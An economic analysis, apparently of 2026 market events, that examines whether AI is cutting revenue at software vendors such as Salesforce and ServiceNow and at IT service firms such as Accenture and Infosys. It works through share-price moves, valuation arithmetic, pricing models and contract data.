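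In March, Damodaran criticized both sides in *The AI Disruption* (2026), arguing that a scenario is of little use until its author says how likely it is. He proposed sorting scenarios into possible, plausible and probable, and judged Citrini's possible but implausible because earlier technologies had spread slowly. He thought it probable that AI would shrink the workforce in some businesses, but over a longer period than its promoters expect. In his view, software was an early target because it is profitable, runs on logic and rules, and has little protection from regulators. Within software, he expected programs that people use directly to hold up better than those that run in the background. Chen and Gupta's account of agents implies nearly the opposite, because in it the vendor loses contact with users and keeps only the database.

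His demand for probabilities applies to share prices too. If a Citrini-like outcome would destroy 80% of a software firm's value and investors give it a 10% chance, the firm's share price should fall 8%. A 26% fall would require investors to give that outcome a chance of about one in three.

### What a 26% fall can mean

Suppose investors in a software firm require a 9% yearly return and expect its cash flow to grow 5% a year forever. The price is then 1 / (0.09 − 0.05) = 25 times next year's cash flow. After a 26% fall, the price is 18.5 times that cash flow. Each row of this table shows a change in one belief that would produce the lower price.

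| Belief | Before the fall | After the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth, forever | 5% | 3.6% |
| Yearly growth for nine years, then 5% again | 5% | 0.8% |
| Cash flow in every future year, compared with the old forecast | 100% | 74% |
| Chance that the firm is about to become worthless | 0% | 26% |
| Chance each year that its cash flow ends for good | 0% | 1.3% |
| Return that investors require | 9% | 10.4% |

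The price alone can't show which belief changed, because each row would explain it equally well, and so would a mixture of smaller changes. The rows describe very different futures. For example, a firm whose growth slows from 5% to 3.6% is still healthy, with cash flow 1.3% below the old forecast after one year and 13% below it after ten.

Profit forecasts give limited evidence of why the shares fell. In March the investment manager Goelzer (2026) noted that analysts were still raising their earnings estimates for many software firms as share prices dropped. Investors were therefore probably worried about later years or asking for a higher return, rather than expecting profits to collapse in the next year. Jonathan McMullan of the fund manager Schroders described something close to the second reason when he told Reuters that fast progress in AI made long-term valuations harder to defend.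 An investor who still expects 5% growth but is much less sure of it may pay less for the shares.

Cash flow can also fall without revenue falling. A vendor that keeps 30 cents of each dollar of revenue as cash loses 26% of its cash flow if it starts spending another 7.8 cents on AI models. Its customers pay the same as before, and the lab has a new customer. If the vendor instead gives its customers 7.8 cents in discounts, shareholders lose the same amount and the share price is the same, but the lab gets nothing.

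### How shares react when labs release models

One sell-off can have many causes, so researchers have averaged share movements over many AI announcements. An event study by Borri and colleagues covered 29 model releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek and 36 by other developers. They estimated each share's normal movement from trading 250 to 30 days before a release, then measured how much shares in the companies most exposed to AI use outperformed shares in the least exposed.

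From the day before a release to the day after, the gap averaged 1.09 percentage points for the five leading developers and 0.29 points for the others. From the release day to five trading days later, it averaged 1.23 and 0.71 points. Investors evidently respond to news about what the best models can do. But the gap could equally come from AI suppliers rising or software firms falling, and it is much smaller than the 18% that Thomson Reuters lost in a day.

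Short windows can also miss the reaction. Anthropic released the Cowork plug-ins on a Friday and the worst falls came on Tuesday, so a study that stopped one trading day after the release would have recorded almost nothing. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes a similar delay. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after outside analyses had circulated. The reaction to Kimi K3, another of the models studied, was immediate. The largest falls after the Kimi release were at labs that sold competing models and had no other business as strong, while Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi lost little. Investors seem to have taken the release to mean more competition among model suppliers, which should help software vendors because they buy models.

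*AI Agents in Financial Markets* also measured trading volume around 24 February. Volume roughly doubled for the vendors that service old computer systems and for the software and infrastructure firms in the comparison group, and it rose by nearly half for financial firms that rely on old systems. Only part of this increased trading was accompanied by sharply lower prices. Overlapping news is a further problem, because the study's three-day window begins on 23 February, when shares fell after the Citrini memo, and includes the day Anthropic announced its partnerships. The average price changes may therefore combine reactions to bad news and good news.

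AI releases may also move the discount rate. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) tracked US government bonds around releases of closed models, which only the developer can run or license, and open ones, which anyone can download. Yields on 30-year inflation-protected bonds fell by 0.07 to 0.10 percentage points after closed releases and rose by 0.07 to 0.09 points after open ones. The statistical support is mixed, with p-values from 0.03 to 0.19. If investors required a return 0.1 percentage points lower, the price of the firm valued at 25 times its cash flow would rise by about 2.6%. Anthropic's and OpenAI's main models are closed, so if this effect is real, it pushed software shares up in February, and the bad news about software outweighed it.

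### The recovery

After falling 26%, software shares rose 35% within six months, which returned them to their earlier level. Between July and September, the S&P 500 software and services index had its biggest quarterly gain since 2020, Sunil reports, and on 6 October it reached its highest level since November 2025. At the end of March, the financial data firm LSEG expected the sector's 2026 earnings to grow 13.8%. By October, it expected growth of 20.6%.

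Better earnings explain only a small part of the rise. If growth is 20.6% instead of 13.8%, earnings for the year are 6% higher. *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that IGV gained 41% between 13 April and 12 October, three times as much as a fund that follows the S&P 500. The earnings figures cover an index whose holdings differ from IGV's, but a 41% gain in price and a 6% gain in earnings suggest that investors were paying about a third more for each dollar of expected 2026 earnings. Ehsan reaches the same conclusion and warns that one weak season of company forecasts could reverse the increase.

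In terms of the 25-times firm, investors behaved as if expected permanent growth had dropped from 5% to 3.6% and then returned to 5% within about nine months. Hardly anything a company could report in nine months would justify such large changes to a permanent growth forecast. A change in investors' required return or mood explains much of the swing at least as well. AI also didn't get worse over that period, so if investors had sold in February because the models were too good, they should have been more worried by the better models of October.

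Investors may have learned something about the speed of disruption, though. Rebecca Wettemann, who heads the research firm Valoir, told Sunil that it had come nowhere near as fast as some people on Wall Street expected. *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Henriques, 2026) described how the pessimists' argument had changed by August, from the death of software firms to weaker pricing power and more expensive customers. Henriques considered the new argument wrong too, citing the years of customer records that Salesforce holds. But it is more believable than the first, and it implies that AI would absorb less of the revenue, because a vendor with weak pricing power loses money mostly to its own customers.

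Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management thought the real test might come in the second half of 2027, when new data centres could make AI coding a bigger threat. That fits Flight's argument about computing costs. If a shortage of computing capacity has protected software vendors, that protection will weaken as the labs and cloud companies add capacity.

### A wide gap between firms

ServiceNow had a worse October than the one Citrini had imagined. On October 28 its share price was only about 2% below its level at the start of the year. The company then reported its third-quarter results, and the shares were down 19% before the market opened the next morning, according to Moadel (2026), in *ServiceNow Tumbles 19% as Slower Contract Growth Overshadows Raised AI Target*. They closed down 27%, according to AiSeek's *ServiceNow shares fell 26.95% after Q3 report; Pomerantz opened investor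 investigation* (2026).

The results were close to what analysts expected. Revenue had grown 20.5%, slightly more than forecast. Net profit fell about 45%, but adjusted earnings, the figure that analysts forecast, were $1.00 a share against an expected $1.02. The shortfall came mainly from lower interest income and from higher debt costs after ServiceNow bought the security company Armis. According to TMTPost's *ServiceNow绩后重挫超24%，拖累美股AI应用软件股下跌*, investors were alarmed by a forecast that revenue under contract for the next 12 months would grow 18.5%, down from 20.5%. In the Citrini story, the growth of new contracts fell from 23% to 14%, and customers cancelled licences because they had dismissed staff. The real company reported a much smaller slowdown, yet its share price fell one and a half times as far as in the story. Investors who had read the story may have quickly noticed the similarity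 to its opening scene.

In November the selling moved to chipmakers. The technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 fell more than 20% from its peak, with semiconductors losing most. Herbert (2026), in *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a Financial Times article in Arabic translation, links the slump partly to the US midterm elections, when Democrats won Congress and investors began to fear a political reaction against data centres. MarketWatch's *Salesforce earnings will give a status check* (2026) also cites the resignation and return of Nvidia's chief executive and doubts about how the industry would finance its construction. Software held up better, and institutional investors moved money into it from chips. By 26 November both chip and software shares were slightly down for the year. Max Uleer of Deutsche Bank said investors now saw chips the way they had seen software six to nine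 months earlier.

Software's nearly flat average conceals a very wide spread.

| Company | Main products | Share price, change in 2026 to late November |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Computer security | +89% |
| CrowdStrike | Computer security | +72% |
| Salesforce | Sales and customer records | down more than 30% |
| Adobe | Design and document software | down more than 30% |
| ServiceNow | Office workflows | −43% |
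| Intuit | Tax and accounting software | −58% |

The ServiceNow figure is from 20 November, and the others are Herbert's. This spread is better evidence about AI than the index is, because a change in general mood can't explain it. Security companies gained because AI creates work for them. William Blair's Jonathan Ho told MarketWatch that investors used to see them as threatened by AI and now see them as a requirement for using it. Another analyst said the enthusiasm began with Anthropic's release of its Mythos model. Intuit is at the other end of the spread, and its products help people do the kind of rule-based accounting work that Bek wants AI to finish for them. Adobe and Salesforce charge by the user for many of their products. The order is roughly what the thesis predicts, but each firm also has its own troubles, and six well-known shares are not a representative sample.

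Salesforce's worst day in November shows how hard it is to attribute even a single fall to one cause. On the 17th its shares lost 9.45% and closed at $194.52, though the company had announced nothing. AktienCheck's *Salesforce Aktie* (2026) lists the explanations given at the time. One was that a series of technology outages had made investors nervous that software firms were vulnerable to misuse of AI. Another was that fund managers were selling software shares to free up money for Anthropic's stock market listing. A fear from earlier in the year, that agents would do work for which companies now buy Salesforce licences, lay behind both. Earlier in the month the rating agency S&P had also lowered the company's credit rating because of its acquisitions and payments to shareholders.

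If the second explanation is right, the money that moved from a software company to a lab that day was investors' capital, not customers' revenue. A fund that has to sell something to buy Anthropic shares may choose Salesforce without any view of which company customers will pay in 2030. Professional opinion was no guide either, since the price targets of 56 analysts who follow Salesforce ranged from $165 to $475 in mid-November.

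On 2 December Salesforce reported that quarterly revenue had risen 13% to $11.63 billion, above the $11.47 billion that analysts expected. Its earnings beat forecasts for the seventh quarter in a row, according to *Salesforce Beat Earnings but Is Down 10% and Nearly 28% This Year* (Jadeja, 2026). Days earlier an analyst had told MarketWatch that results even modestly above forecasts should lift the shares. They fell more than 10% in evening trading because the company forecast growth of only 8% to 10% for the current quarter, according to *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026). The Nasdaq 100 lost 2.6% on 4 December, and by that evening Salesforce shares were down 30% for 2026, according to *Salesforce's Revenue Grew 13%, but Its Stock Is Down 30% This Year* (Lange, 2026).

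The midpoint of the company's revenue forecast was about 1% below what analysts had hoped for. In the 25-times example, a 10% fall in price corresponds to permanent growth of just under 4.6% instead of 5%, so investors needed to become only slightly more pessimistic to cause a fall of that size. Marc Benioff, the chief executive, assured analysts that the seats customers buy for their employees were "durable". The forecast covers only total revenue, so it doesn't show whether customers were giving up seats, bargaining harder or just signing later.

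## Are software companies losing revenue to AI?

Large software companies' revenue was still growing when their shares fell. ServiceNow's revenue rose 20.5% in the same quarter that it lost a fourth of its market value. Salesforce allows a more detailed test of whether AI is taking revenue, because it charges by the seat for many products and keeps customer records that AI agents could consult in place of employees. Its executives have also answered questions about seats, renewals and AI pricing at length. Salesforce's growth has held steady, though part of it came from acquisitions.

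### Growth with and without acquisitions

Late in 2024, Salesforce forecast growth of 8% to 9% for the year to January 2025, according to guidance reproduced by Earnings Whispers. Revenue rose 10% to $41.5 billion in the year to January 2026, according to its annual report. Reported growth has since been higher, but it includes sales from Informatica, a data-management company that Salesforce bought.

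The table subtracts them and uses subscription and support revenue, which excludes consulting work. The figures come from Salesforce's published results for the last quarter before the deal closed (Salesforce, 2025) and the next three quarters (Salesforce, 2026), and from Eastmoney's *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13% 上调全年营收指引中值* (2026) for October 2026. The last column shows contracted revenue that Salesforce expects to book within 12 months, and it still includes Informatica.

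| Quarter ending | Subscription growth, reported | Without Informatica | Growth in contracted revenue, next 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| January 2026 | 13% | about 9% | 16% |
| April 2026 | 14% | about 9% | 14% |
| July 2026 | 12% | about 7% | 14% |
| October 2026 | 14% | about 9% | 14% |

The forecast of 8% to 10% growth that sent the shares down on 2 December is therefore less bad than it looks, because the underlying growth rate has hardly changed. Revenue grew 13% in the quarter before, but Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) puts Informatica's share of that quarter's revenue at $470 million, and without it growth was between 8% and 9%. Informatica was already part of Salesforce in January 2026, so it adds little to growth from now on.

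Other acquisitions inflate the forecast slightly. In August Salesforce (2026) expected two purchases, Contentful and Fin, to add $200 million of revenue by January. Wheatley puts the price of Fin at $3.6 billion and lists two further deals, Braze for about $5.6 billion and Cresta for $2.7 billion. Fin and Cresta automate customer service, where AI threatens Salesforce's own seats most directly. A software company can keep its revenue growing by buying its challengers, but its shareholders then pay for the disruption through the purchase prices. Saha and Panda (2026), in *Salesforce postQ*, report that Salesforce is targeting about $63 billion in revenue by its 2030 financial year. That target also depends on acquisitions. It requires growth of about 11% a year, faster than the company now grows without them.

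The older products are growing too. In May Salesforce (2026) began reporting revenue in two groups. Agentforce Apps, which consists largely of established products for sales, service and marketing, along with the messaging service Slack, grew 7.6% to $7.2 billion in the July quarter. The other group, which covers data and the underlying platform, grew 20.3% to $3.6 billion. Without Informatica, it grew about 6%.

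### Seats, renewals and home-made replacements

Total revenue can hide losses, so customers' seats and contracts are more direct evidence. On an earnings call in August, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, responded to the pessimists' predictions one by one (Salesforce, 2026). He told analysts that seats had grown over the year in the sales and service products and in Slack, that customers were signing longer contracts, and that attrition was near its lowest level ever. Attrition, the share of yearly revenue that a vendor loses when customers cancel or cut back, was about 8% in autumn 2025, according to MarketBeat's *Salesforce Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

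At that rate, customers who paid $100 a year ago pay $92 today, before any upgrades. If upgrades add $12, the vendor's net revenue retention, which compares what last year's customers pay now with what they paid then, is 104%. Salesforce's subscriptions bring in about $43 billion a year, so each extra point of attrition would cost it about $430 million. AI has not caused a visible wave of cancellations at Salesforce. Benioff's claim about seats is less informative because it would be true whether they grew 1% or 10%.

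Revenue from upgrades can also offset lost seats. Miguel Milano, the chief operating officer, said that 5% of the people who use the sales and service products had premium licences, which cost 60% to 80% more. If a vendor loses 65 of 1,000 seats that cost $100 each, but a tenth of the remaining users upgrade and pay 70% more, its revenue stays at about $100,000. To tell whether AI is reducing seats, an investor needs the number of seats and the average price, which revenue growth doesn't show.

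Salesforce's August call also included David Friedberg, a customer who runs the plant-breeding company Ohalo and had tried to replace this kind of software. He used AI to write a customer-records program over a weekend, but chose Salesforce after realising how much work maintenance, user accounts and security would take. One employee set up Salesforce in under a month with Claude and the coding tool Cursor. Friedberg is a friend of Benioff's and, by his own description, one of Salesforce's smallest customers, so his choice is weak evidence about the market.

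Friedberg also said that Ohalo has dropped all the industry-specific software it used to buy and now writes its own. He reasons that a company gains nothing by rebuilding a messaging service that works the same way everywhere, but gains a lot from tools that fit its own way of breeding plants or finding farmers. If other companies agree, the first losses will fall on specialised vendors, many of them much smaller than Salesforce, and will be hard to find in the results of the largest software companies.

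Some of the revenue that software companies lose will go to other software vendors. Ohalo left a Salesforce competitor's product for Salesforce, and Benioff named a hospital group and a security company among the customers that had switched from ServiceNow to Salesforce's IT service product. AI made Ohalo's switch quicker, and the lab that supplied the model earned a little from its use, but most of the money stayed with software companies.

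### From seats to usage and results

Vendors are changing how they charge partly because an AI agent doesn't need a seat. Salesforce first charged $2 for each conversation that Agentforce, its AI agent product, had with a customer. In May 2025 it added a price of $0.10 for each action, such as updating a record (Salesforce, 2025). At that price, a complaint that takes the agent five actions to settle costs $0.50, and one that takes 30 costs $3. ServiceNow and Workday have also begun to charge for AI by use, according to the technology publication The Information. In April 2026 Adobe was taking steps towards charging for results.

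Companies still charge per seat alongside these prices. Microsoft sells its Copilot assistant this way and has more than 30 million paid seats, according to Jadeja's *Salesforce Just Stopped Reporting Agentforce Revenue. Here's What It Means for Shareholders* (2026). Salesforce charges per seat for AI that helps employees, since a premium licence covers their usage, and uses credits for AI that deals with the public. In September it introduced prices based on outcomes, according to Quartr's *Salesforce (CRM) Status update summary* (2026). Benioff said Salesforce offers several pricing models because customers want to pay in different ways and the company is too big to offer only one. LeMagIT's *Dreamforce 2026* (2026) warns that so many models could cause friction with customers.

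Usage pricing shifts risk to the buyer, who no longer knows the year's bill in advance. Salesforce's *How We Cut Inference Spend by Right-Sizing Our Models* says that Uber spent its whole AI budget in four months. Surveys suggest that overruns are common. In a February 2026 survey of 500 finance leaders by DoiT and Sapio Research, 79% reported AI cost overruns in the past year (Chen, 2026, *Agentforce ARR Tops 200% as Salesforce Stock Falls 3%*). In a September survey by Futurum Group, 46.9% were over their AI budget. The two figures differ too much to support a precise estimate, and both only compare AI spending with budgets. A company that overspends on AI might cancel other software to pay for it, but it might also hire fewer people, accept lower profit or use less AI.

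Charging by outcome moves the risk back to the vendor. Salesforce's own help agent resolves 64% of its conversations without a person. If each conversation costs $0.20 to run and Salesforce charges $2 for it, 100 conversations bring in $200 and cost $20, or 10% of revenue. If customers paid $2 only for resolved cases, revenue would fall to $128 while the cost stayed at $20, or about 16% of revenue. A J.P. Morgan analyst cited by TIKR likewise said that a failed task can use computing without earning Salesforce anything, though the company could raise its margins by sending each task to the cheapest model able to do it.

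### How much of Agentforce is new money?

Salesforce's Agentforce is the main evidence that a software company can profit from agents. According to Henriques, its annual recurring revenue grew from $100 million to $1.5 billion within 18 months of its launch. Annual recurring revenue is what customers would pay over a year at the present rate. The $1.5 billion is about 3% of Salesforce's total revenue.

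Part of the increase in the Agentforce figure comes from counting more products. From the July quarter, the figure also includes Slackbot, an assistant inside Slack, and Headless 360, which gives outside programs access to Salesforce. Jadeja reports that in December Salesforce stopped giving a separate figure and included AI in the group that covers data and the platform. ServiceNow doesn't publish separate AI revenue either.

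Some Agentforce revenue probably came from Salesforce's other products. CX Today's *Salesforce Reframes AI Model Competition Around Enterprise Work and Agents* quotes a remark that half of Agentforce bookings in the quarter to January 2026 were credits and half were upgrades to more expensive licences. When a customer upgrades from a $100 licence to a $170 one, only $70 is new revenue, whichever product Salesforce counts it under. Customers can also convert user licences into usage credits, as IBRS's *Salesforce's New AI Pricing Model Delivers Transparency* explains. A company that swaps 50 licences for credits of the same value increases Agentforce revenue without increasing Salesforce's total revenue.

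Repeat purchases are better evidence of demand. Milano said that half of the July quarter's Agentforce bookings came from customers who had used up their credits and wanted more. He also said that, on average, customers double their yearly orders from Salesforce after they start using agents. That average may overstate the agents' effect, because companies that are already expanding are more likely to try a new product.

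Salesforce has kept its customers' spending as they buy AI agents, but agents have not yet made the company grow faster. In the year to July 2026, Agentforce's recurring revenue rose by a little over $1 billion, while Salesforce's total annualized revenue, excluding Informatica, rose by about $2.6 billion. Agentforce therefore accounts for roughly 40% of the increase, and everything else grew by about 4%. In 2024, when Agentforce brought in almost nothing, the whole company was growing 8% to 9%. Either customers paid for agents partly with money they would have spent on other Salesforce products, or demand for those products slowed for unrelated reasons and Agentforce helped offset the slowdown.

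The labs' share of this revenue appears to be small. Benioff expected Salesforce to spend $300 million on Anthropic's models in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Salesforce expects to spend $300 million on Anthropic tokens this year* (2026). That is about 0.6% of Salesforce's revenue, and almost all of the spending is for coding by Salesforce's own engineers. Salesforce would have this development cost even if no customer used Agentforce.

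Constellation Research's *Rightsizing open models may cut your AI inference spend* explains that Agentforce once used a single rented model, so the bill rose with traffic, and Salesforce had to choose between charging customers more and rebuilding the system. It rebuilt, and moved work to smaller models tuned for particular tasks. Suppose an action that sells for $0.10 requires a model to read 5,000 tokens and write 500. At Anthropic's prices for Opus 5.5, that costs $0.03, so the lab would collect 30 cents of each dollar. A model at a tenth of the price would reduce that to three cents, and if Salesforce ran the model itself, no lab would collect anything. On the whole $1.5 billion, labs would collect $450 million a year in the first case and $45 million in the second. According to Saha and Panda, Salesforce expects to maintain or improve its gross margin, which would be difficult if its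 payments to labs rose as fast as its AI sales.

### Who profits from the stored data?

Henriques argues that AI models will become a commodity, rather than software as pessimists expect. Several labs sell models of similar quality, and the price of a given ability falls every year, but customer records don't become cheaper in the same way. An AI agent trying to close a sale needs a record of what the customer bought, what went wrong last time and which discount the finance department approved, and much of that history is in Salesforce. Analysts at Wells Fargo summarised the idea as "lower cost of intelligence increases value of incumbent data". Demand for a product usually rises when something people use with it becomes cheaper.

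Some of Salesforce's figures fit this. Benioff said that requests from agents to its systems rose sixfold and that nine of the ten leading AI companies are customers. Their spending with Salesforce rose 435% in a year, though he gave no starting amount. If the labs themselves buy customer-records software, they presumably don't think a model can replace it yet.

But Henriques also relies on the number of records that Salesforce has processed, 216 trillion in 2026, which is weak evidence of what data the company holds. In the July quarter, its data product took in 104 trillion records, 82 trillion of them through Zero Copy, a feature that reads data where another system stores it. A customer could give an outside agent the same access to those records.

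Data can also be valuable without earning much for the company that stores it. The records belong to the customer, and AI is making them easier to move. Benioff told Friedberg that setting up Salesforce might once have taken six months to a year, whereas Ohalo needed less than a month. The same tools could help another customer leave Salesforce just as quickly, and a customer that can leave within a month can negotiate harder over its renewal.

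Salesforce's partnership with Anthropic will test both arguments. Their joint product, Claudeforce, lets employees work with Salesforce records through Claude. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a colleague asking Claude for the company's largest pending deals and the risks of each. All the information came from Salesforce. Salesforce has since released a similar connection for ChatGPT. These products give the labs the daily contact with users that software vendors used to have, much as Chen and Gupta predicted.

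For now Salesforce requires a premium licence for that access. It has not decided what to charge when a customer's own agents use its systems without the usual screens. A Goldman Sachs analyst asked on the August call whether such customers would pay as much as others, and the finance chief, Robin Washington, replied that the company was still working on it. Benioff said, "We're still trapped in some ways in old per user pricing models".

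Suppose a company pays a software vendor $10,000 a month for 100 seats. Agents then take over most of the routine work, and the company keeps 40 premium licences at $170 each, for a total of $6,800 a month. To recover the other $3,200 at $0.10 an action, the vendor needs the agents to perform 32,000 chargeable actions a month. Busy agents could easily do that many, but the customer might not agree to pay $0.10 each time its own agent looks at its own data, when it could copy the records once into a cheap database. The stored-data argument explains convincingly why customers will still need the records in five years, but it is much less convincing about how much they will pay for them.

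### Why revenue reacts late

Even if customers had begun to demand large discounts early in 2026, most of the effect would not yet appear in vendors' reported revenue. Business software contracts often run for several years, and vendors book the price evenly over the term. Salesforce books more than 95% of its revenue this way, according to Saha and Panda.

Suppose a vendor's customers all have three-year contracts, with the same number expiring each month, and every customer that renews from January onward gets a 20% discount. Only a third of contracts come up for renewal in the first year, and those customers pay the new price for half the year on average, so revenue is just 3.3% lower than it would have been without the discount. The shortfall grows to 10% in the second year, 16.7% in the third and the full 20% in the fourth. If the vendor would otherwise have grown 9% in the first year,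 it still reports growth of more than 5% and looks healthy.

By the same arithmetic, discounts of 20% starting in February 2026, when software shares crashed, would have lowered Salesforce's revenue in the quarter to October by about 4%. Growth excluding Informatica was only about one percentage point lower than a year before, so an immediate, general price cut of that size is unlikely, unless new sales offset it. A 5% cut would have lowered revenue by about 1% by then, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation.

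Changes in demand show up in signed contracts sooner than in revenue. In October 2026 Salesforce had $65.3 billion under contract, of which it expected to record $33.6 billion as revenue within a year. The remaining $31.7 billion, due after that, was only 5% more than the $30.1 billion a year earlier, even with Informatica's contracts included. This slow growth is consistent with customers hesitating to commit to software for the long term, and it is hard to reconcile with Benioff's statement that contracts are getting longer. The timing of a few very large renewals could also explain it, since the amount left on a three-year contract signed in 2024 shrinks as the end date approaches, whether or not the customer plans to renew.

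## Are consulting, outsourcing and other service firms losing revenue to AI?

Clients that pay for labour by the hour can cut their spending within weeks, so AI should reduce revenue at service firms sooner than at software vendors with three-year contracts. At some of India's large IT firms, revenue from older lines of work is already shrinking. Most of the decline appears to go back to clients as lower prices, and revenue from new AI-related work has roughly offset it.

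### One contract, three ways to charge

Suppose a client pays an IT firm $1 million a year to maintain its systems. Ten engineers do the work in 20,000 hours and cost the firm $700,000. AI then cuts the hours by 30%, so the firm needs only seven engineers, and it pays $20,000 a year for the AI.

| Arrangement | Revenue | Wages and AI | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $1,000,000 | $700,000 | $300,000 |
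| $50 an hour | $700,000 | $510,000 | $190,000 |
| $100,000 per engineer, client keeps all ten | $1,000,000 | $720,000 | $280,000 |
| Fixed fee, until renewal | $1,000,000 | $510,000 | $490,000 |
| Fixed fee, after a 20% price cut at renewal | $800,000 | $510,000 | $290,000 |

With hourly billing, revenue falls by 30% and profit by 37%. Charging by headcount has the same result if the client lets three of the ten engineers go. If the client keeps all ten, it gets about 43% more work for the same money. With a fixed fee, the firm's profit rises by almost two thirds until the client asks for a share of the saving. A 20% price cut brings profit almost back to where it started, so steady profits can hide a 20% fall in revenue.

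These figures assume the firm dismisses the three spare engineers or finds them other paid work. If they stay on the payroll with nothing to do, the firm that bills by the hour makes a loss of $20,000.

Large firms now do most of their work for fixed prices. At Accenture, one of the largest consulting and IT service firms, fixed-price work makes up more than 65% of new bookings (the value of contracts that clients sign), according to AlphaSense's *Accenture PLC Earnings*. At its rival Cognizant, fixed-price work and work charged per transaction brought in nearly 58% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up more than five percentage points in four years, according to *Cognizant Q3 Earnings* (Gandharv, 2026).

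The savings from AI look modest so far. More than half of Cognizant's software development used AI by the end of September, but revenue per employee, excluding trainees, had risen only a little over 3%. If all its work took 30% fewer hours and prices held, each employee could bring in 43% more. Either AI saves far less across the whole firm than on the best projects, or clients already receive most of the savings.

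### Growth, contracts and prices

The table shows the latest quarterly results of four large firms, with growth at constant exchange rates. Accenture's quarter ended in August and the others' in September. The figures come from AlphaSense, Yang's *Cognizant Earnings* (2026), Gandharv's *Infosys Q2 Earnings* (2026), EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026) and Dhruvaraj's *India’s IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (2026).

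| Firm | Revenue growth | Contracts signed | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | 7% on the year | $22.2 billion in the quarter, up 5% | 15.3% |
| Cognizant | 5% on the year | $28.7 billion in 12 months, up 4% | 16.3% |
| Infosys | 1.2% on the previous quarter | $5.2 billion of large deals in the quarter | 21% |
| Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) | 0.5% on the previous quarter | $9.6 billion in the quarter | 24% |

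Accenture's growth had picked up from 3% in the quarter before. The company forecasts growth of 3% to 6% for the year to August 2027, but acquisitions should supply 2 to 2.5 points of that, so the existing business may grow by 0.5% to 4%. Management said prices were stable over the past year as a whole but lower in many parts of the business in the last quarter. Accenture had more than 798,000 employees in June and plans to keep hiring in every market in the coming year, though fewer people than in the past year.

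Cognizant's bookings are weaker than the 4% increase suggests. In July, Cognizant (2026) reported 12-month bookings of $29.1 billion, and that rolling total fell by $400 million in the following quarter. Clients therefore signed about $400 million less in that quarter than in the same quarter of 2025, when Cognizant (2025) had already reported a 5% decline. The company also cut the top of its 2026 growth forecast from 5.5% to 4.4%. Yang lowered his forecast too, because companies were unsure how much to spend on optional IT projects. Cognizant's revenue is growing faster than its staff. Revenue grew 5% and revenue per employee grew 3%, which implies a workforce about 2% larger than a year earlier, when the company employed 349,800 people (Business Standard, 2025).

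The share of Infosys's revenue that comes from AI work rose from 8.2% in the June quarter to 10.5% in the September quarter, according to the company's published figures. If total revenue in the June quarter is set at $100, AI work brought in $8.20 and everything else $91.80. On the same scale, AI work brought in about $10.60 in the September quarter and everything else about $90.60. The older business therefore shrank by 1.3% in three months, or about 5% a year. Some of this decline may be relabelling, since a maintenance contract can move into the AI category when engineers start using AI on it, and EconoTimes notes that firms define AI revenue differently. Infosys has also cut its revenue growth forecast for the year to March 2027 from 1.5–3% to 1–2%, according to *Infosys cuts FY27 revenue growth guidance to 1-2%, Q2 profit rises 6%* (Dhruvaraj, 2026).

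IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026) reports that analysts at BNP Paribas India found a similar pattern across 15 Indian IT firms. AI work was growing, but clients wanted the productivity gains passed on to them, which was "shrinking the legacy books". The analysts thought that revenue excluding acquisitions would probably be lower in the year to March 2027 than in the year before. This is the most direct evidence that AI is reducing large service firms' revenue. But it is evidence of clients paying less, and in the maintenance example AI sellers would receive only $20,000 of the original $1 million.

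AI is only one cause of service firms' weak revenue. Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) lists economic uncertainty and geopolitical volatility alongside pressure from AI. On its June earnings call, Accenture (2026) said the conflict in the Middle East had cost it about $100 million in revenue in one quarter, or half a percent of the total, and that its US federal business had reduced growth by a percentage point. Cognizant's revenue from financial services has grown by more than 10% for three quarters in a row, even though banks have plenty of the routine work that AI is supposed to take over.

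The French firm Capgemini did better still, with revenue up 11.7% in the third quarter and its second forecast increase of the year (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *Capgemini Q3 revenue rises 11.7% as AI demand drives second upgrade*). Part of that growth came from buying WNS, an outsourcing company, in late 2025. Even so, results that differ this much between firms are hard to reconcile with a general move away from outside labour.

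### Share prices fell further than revenue

The early 2026 sell-off began with software and legal information stocks and spread to other services within weeks. ION Analytics' *Anthropic’s white-collar doomsaying perfect pre-IPO theatre* describes investors worrying that companies would use AI to produce their own legal documents, financial research and the advice they buy from investment banks. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had just predicted in an essay that AI would disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. ION Analytics called the essay a "terrific sales pitch" for a company about to sell shares, since Anthropic needed investors to believe only that Claude might replace these firms.

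Before their autumn results, the shares of the 15 Indian firms were down about 23% for the year. They then rose by a median of 5%. Thomson Reuters and RELX had already recovered some of their losses in late February. Accenture's shares were at one point down nearly 60% from their peak, according to Sirois (2026), in *Accenture Lost 15% Over a Year*.

Much of Accenture's fall came after software shares had started to recover. The average price it paid to buy back its own shares, a rough guide to the market price, fell by a third, from $198.84 between March and May to $131.89 between June and August. On 18 June, it reported that new bookings had fallen 3% at constant exchange rates. Jain and Khandelwal (2026) say in *Accenture postQ* that the weakness was greatest in managed services, where Accenture runs systems and business functions for its clients. The timing suggests that investors were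 reacting to news about services, not just to the general mood about AI.

Investors were very pessimistic about Accenture in the summer, when its shares traded at $132. The company expects earnings of about $14.60 a share in the year to August 2027. If it paid out all its earnings and they never grew, a share would be worth $162 to investors who required a 9% return. The growth premium was therefore negative at $132, and the price implied that profits would shrink by about 2% a year forever. Investors who expected flat profits but required an 11% return would have paid the same price.

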